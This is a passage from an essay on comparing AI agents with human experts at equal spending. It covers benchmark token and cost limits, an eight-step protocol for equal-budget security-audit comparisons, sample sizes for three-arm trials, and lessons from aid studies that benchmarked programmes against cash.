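Evaluators are just as vague about what the AI could spend. McFadyen and colleagues found no cost limit in 57 of the 61 benchmark papers, company announcements and leaderboards they collected, and no token limit in 42. One of the four sources with a cost limit, the paper that introduced the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, gives a limit of $2, which would buy 48 seconds of an engineer's time at $150 an hour.

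STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts, would fill many of these gaps. Developers who follow it report who the human participants were, how they recruited them, how much time and what tools the participants had, and what motivated them to do well. They also report the most time and tokens a model could use. STREAM doesn't require the total spent on either side, although its sample answers come close to giving it. One describes 15 hypothetical experts who each have up to eight hours at $200 an hour, so their pay could reach $24,000 before bonuses. Adding a line for each side's total spending, including failed attempts, would let readers compare budgets directly.

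### What larger budgets reveal

A token limit can make an AI system look incapable by stopping it long before it has cost as much as a person would. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete its simulated attack on a company network. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. At $25 per million, the input price of Claude Mythos Preview, 30 million tokens cost $750, while 20 hours of expert time cost $3,000. An evaluator who stopped the agent at 10 million tokens would record a failure after spending $250, a twelfth of the cost of the expert.

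McFadyen and colleagues found large gains on several other tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very difficult academic questions, models gained about 12 percentage points on average when the token limit rose from 64,000 to 5 million. On 71 cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The newest models tend to benefit most from higher limits. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving up to the limit of 10 million tokens. Repeating a test every year with the same low limit will therefore understate progress.

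Gains from larger budgets often shrink at some point, and a study that compares only one pair of budgets can easily miss that point. The Decoder reports that success rates on two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. But McFadyen and colleagues gained only 0.3 points on one of them, SWE-Bench Pro, by going from 16 million to 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no levelling off in tests of seven models released over eighteen months.

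A larger budget can even make results worse. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes an astronomy task on which agents with the least information scored lower with a long budget than with a short one, probably because they pursued a wrong approach further. Agents that knew more about how the task worked did better with the longer budget.

### A protocol for equal budgets

Suppose a foundation has to decide whether to pay for agents or human auditors to search a program for security flaws. A sound comparison would follow these steps:

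1. State the decision and the result that would change it. The foundation might plan to hire auditors unless agents find at least as many serious flaws for the same money. It should choose its measures of success now, because agents could lead on minor flaws and trail on serious ones.
2. Fix several budgets before anyone sees a result, such as $3,000, $10,000 and $30,000. *InfoAgent* (2026), a study of AI-made infographics, did this on a tiny scale, with four limits between 10 and 25 cents per request. Replaying finished runs is a cheap way to test lower budgets. For *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), researchers rescored finished runs by security agents as if each had had an 80-cent limit. An agent that knew about the limit might have planned differently, so at least one low budget needs fresh runs.
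3. Let each side spend the money as it likes. The auditors could be one senior specialist or three juniors, and the agents could make one long run or ten short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same tokens among ten runs, models solved 61% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam instead of 42%. On FrontierMath the average gain was only 3 points, and the three newest models did worse. These scores give credit if any run succeeds, so the budget also has to cover finding the successful one.
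4. Tell both sides the budget and the scoring rule, and give them the same feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct, further attempts added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9 points without this help. People who never learned whether they were right would be at a serious disadvantage.
5. Count every failure and what it cost. *InfoAgent* treats a request as failed if the money runs out before there is a valid result. An auditor who quits halfway has also failed, and the fee for the unfinished work stays in the human total.
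6. Have specialists check the results without knowing which side produced them. Both sides should use the same report format, since a checker might otherwise recognise the AI's style. The specialists should assess what each side chose to submit, not the best thing it ever produced. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores fell on most benchmarks when only a model's first or last answer counted. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models found good answers and then replaced them with worse ones.
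7. Date the prices and publish the quantities behind them. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a comparison of research agents, prices every input token at the full public rate, without the discount for text a model has already processed. This treats all models alike but can overstate what a buyer would pay. The developers of *PiSAs* (2026), a privacy benchmark, released a record of every model call, so anyone can recalculate the cost later. For people, the equivalent is the hours worked by each grade of staff.
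8. Report the whole curve for each side, at a range of wages. METR's NanoGPT comparison gave different winners at different prices of human work, and the foundation's could too.

The last step needs no extra experiments if the researchers have recorded hours. In the invented results below, the number of flaws auditors find depends only on how long they work, so at a higher wage the same budget pays for fewer hours and they find fewer flaws.

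| Budget | Serious flaws found by agents | By people at $100 an hour | At $150 | At $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| $10,000 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| $30,000 | 7.0 | 12.3 | 9.6 | 5.3 |

A foundation that has to pay $400 an hour, about the rate for the 2023 OpenSSL audit, should choose agents at all three budgets. A foundation that can hire equally good people for $100 an hour should choose agents only at the smallest budget. If the researchers had published only the result for the middle budget at $150 an hour, both foundations would have chosen agents.

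### A three-arm trial

The protocol suits jobs that a buyer can give entirely to people or entirely to AI. To find out whether AI helps someone more than another person would, researchers need three arms, as in the invented trial with a tutor: internet alone, internet plus AI, and internet plus human help that costs the same as the AI.

Such a trial has to be large. Suppose success rates are *p*₁ in one arm and *p*₂ in another. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people each arm needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly:

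n = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If 10% succeed with the internet alone and 20% with AI, the formula gives 196, so researchers need about 200 people per arm, or 600 across the three arms. The invented trial had only 100 per arm and would have missed AI's effect about half the time.

The comparison between AI and human help may need even more people. Distinguishing 20% from 30% takes about 290 people per arm, and distinguishing 20% from 25% takes about 1,090. Comparing every pair of arms without raising the overall risk of a false positive takes about a third more. Researchers should therefore decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter to them.

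Long tasks make the trial expensive. If each participant worked 156 hours at $20 an hour, the figures used to cost the 2025 laboratory trial, paying 600 people would cost $1.9 million. Giving 400 of them $300 each for AI or human help would add only $120,000. For a task that takes one eight-hour day, the whole trial, including this help, would cost about $216,000. Graded scores can also reduce the number of people needed. If AI improves the average score by half a standard deviation, about 64 people per arm are enough.

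The third arm also presents a practical problem. Researchers have to set its budget before they know how much the AI users will spend.

### How aid researchers matched costs they did not know

Development economists have already dealt with this problem when comparing aid programmes with cash. If a programme helps a family less than giving them its cost in cash would have, the donor needs a good reason to run it.

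*Cash versus Kind* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2023) tested a child nutrition programme called Gikuriro in 248 Rwandan villages. The programme offered lessons in nutrition, farming and hygiene, along with seeds, livestock and savings groups. The study randomly assigned 74 villages to the programme, 100 to cash transfers from the charity GiveDirectly, and 74 to neither.

McIntosh and Zeitlin expected the programme to cost $119 per household. In case that estimate was wrong, they randomly assigned 66 of the cash villages to one of three amounts around $119 and gave the other 34 a much larger amount. The programme actually cost $142 per participating household, or $124 per eligible household, including those that did not take part. The cash arms cost $54, $96, $121 and $517 per eligible household. From these results, they could estimate what a cash transfer costing exactly $124 would have achieved.

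Neither the programme nor cash of equal cost measurably improved children's growth within about a year. But households in the programme consumed about 19% less than they would have with the cash. The cash also reduced debt and increased families' assets, while the programme raised savings more. Compared only with villages that received nothing, the programme would have looked like a modest success at raising savings. The comparison with cash shows what families gave up for those savings, including about $28 of consumption a month. However, the programme started later than the cash and had been running for only eight or nine months when the study ended.

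They compared equal spending per household because benefit per dollar can mislead. The smallest transfer had the highest benefit per dollar on four of the five main outcomes they plotted, though most of the differences could have been due to chance. A donor who relied on that ratio would give very small transfers, but only the $517 transfer improved children's growth, and only modestly.

Their other Rwandan study, *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce Readiness Program* (2022), shows how inaccurate a single cost estimate can be. They expected job training to cost $464 per person, but it cost $332. A study with only one cash arm, set at the expected amount, would have favoured cash by spending 40% more per person on it. Even their cheapest cash arm cost $394, so they had to extrapolate down to $332. They estimate that, at equal cost, cash did more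 for income, assets and consumption, and training did more for business knowledge.

In a three-arm AI trial, the researchers could randomly give members of the third arm $150, $300 or $600 to spend on human help. If AI use turned out to cost an average of $350 per person, they could estimate what $350 of human help would have achieved. The amounts should cover a wide range, because an agent's token use is probably harder to predict than the cost of a training course. Participants should be free to choose any kind of human help, such as a tutor or someone to check their work. That is closer to a cash transfer than assigning everyone the same tutor, and it keeps the researchers from underestimating human help by choosing the wrong kind.

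### When a full study is too slow or expensive

Recruiting hundreds of people can take so long that the model researchers planned to test is out of date. The cost can also be hard to justify. To fill in the foundation's table, five teams of auditors might each work 300 hours, which would cost $225,000 at $150 an hour. Five agent runs at $30,000 each would bring the total to $375,000, not including the cost of checking the results.

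Researchers can reuse much of this work. The auditors' results don't depend on the model, so researchers can test each new agent on the same version of the program and pay only for the AI side. This works only if the flaws stay out of the models' training data. Since developers must fix and eventually disclose real flaws, a reusable test may need planted ones.

Reuse is harder in a three-arm trial. If researchers add a new AI arm a year later, its members may differ from the original participants, and the comparison loses the benefit of random assignment. Running a small new internet-only arm at the same time would help show whether the participant pool had changed.

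Findings that people are ahead also need rechecking much sooner than findings that an agent is ahead, because AI is getting better and cheaper. If an agent outperforms people at every tested budget, its successors probably will too.

Whether the cost is reasonable depends on how much money the decision involves. A $375,000 study would be a poor use of funds for someone buying a single $30,000 audit. The same study would cost 3% of the Linux Foundation's $12.5 million for open-source security, and could easily pay for itself by helping the foundation spend the rest on the better option.

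For smaller decisions, cheaper evidence may be enough. Market prices are the easiest to get, but they can replace only half of the human baseline. They show how many hours of human work a budget buys, but not what people would achieve in those hours.

Past audits give both a cost and a result, but for different software. In the OSTIF programmes, each critical or high finding cost from about $38,500 to $175,000. If an agent finds equally serious flaws for $5,000 each, including checking and repair, its cost is well below that range and it is probably the better buy. At $60,000 each, the cost falls within the range, so past audits can't be used to tell whether the agent is the better buy.

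Expert estimates can fit the task more closely, but they can also be badly wrong. The developers in METR's 2025 trial expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. Researchers can reduce such errors by first having the experts estimate the hours for tasks whose human hours are known, then using the results to adjust their other estimates, as METR did for the NanoGPT records.

An estimate is good enough when its likely error is smaller than the cost difference between the humans and the agent. If the experts' estimates are usually within a factor of three and the agent appears to be 20 times cheaper, a trial is unlikely to change the decision. If the agent appears to be only twice as cheap, the researchers could start by paying two or three people to attempt the same task. That is too few for a precise baseline, but it might show that the experts' estimates were far too high or too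 low.
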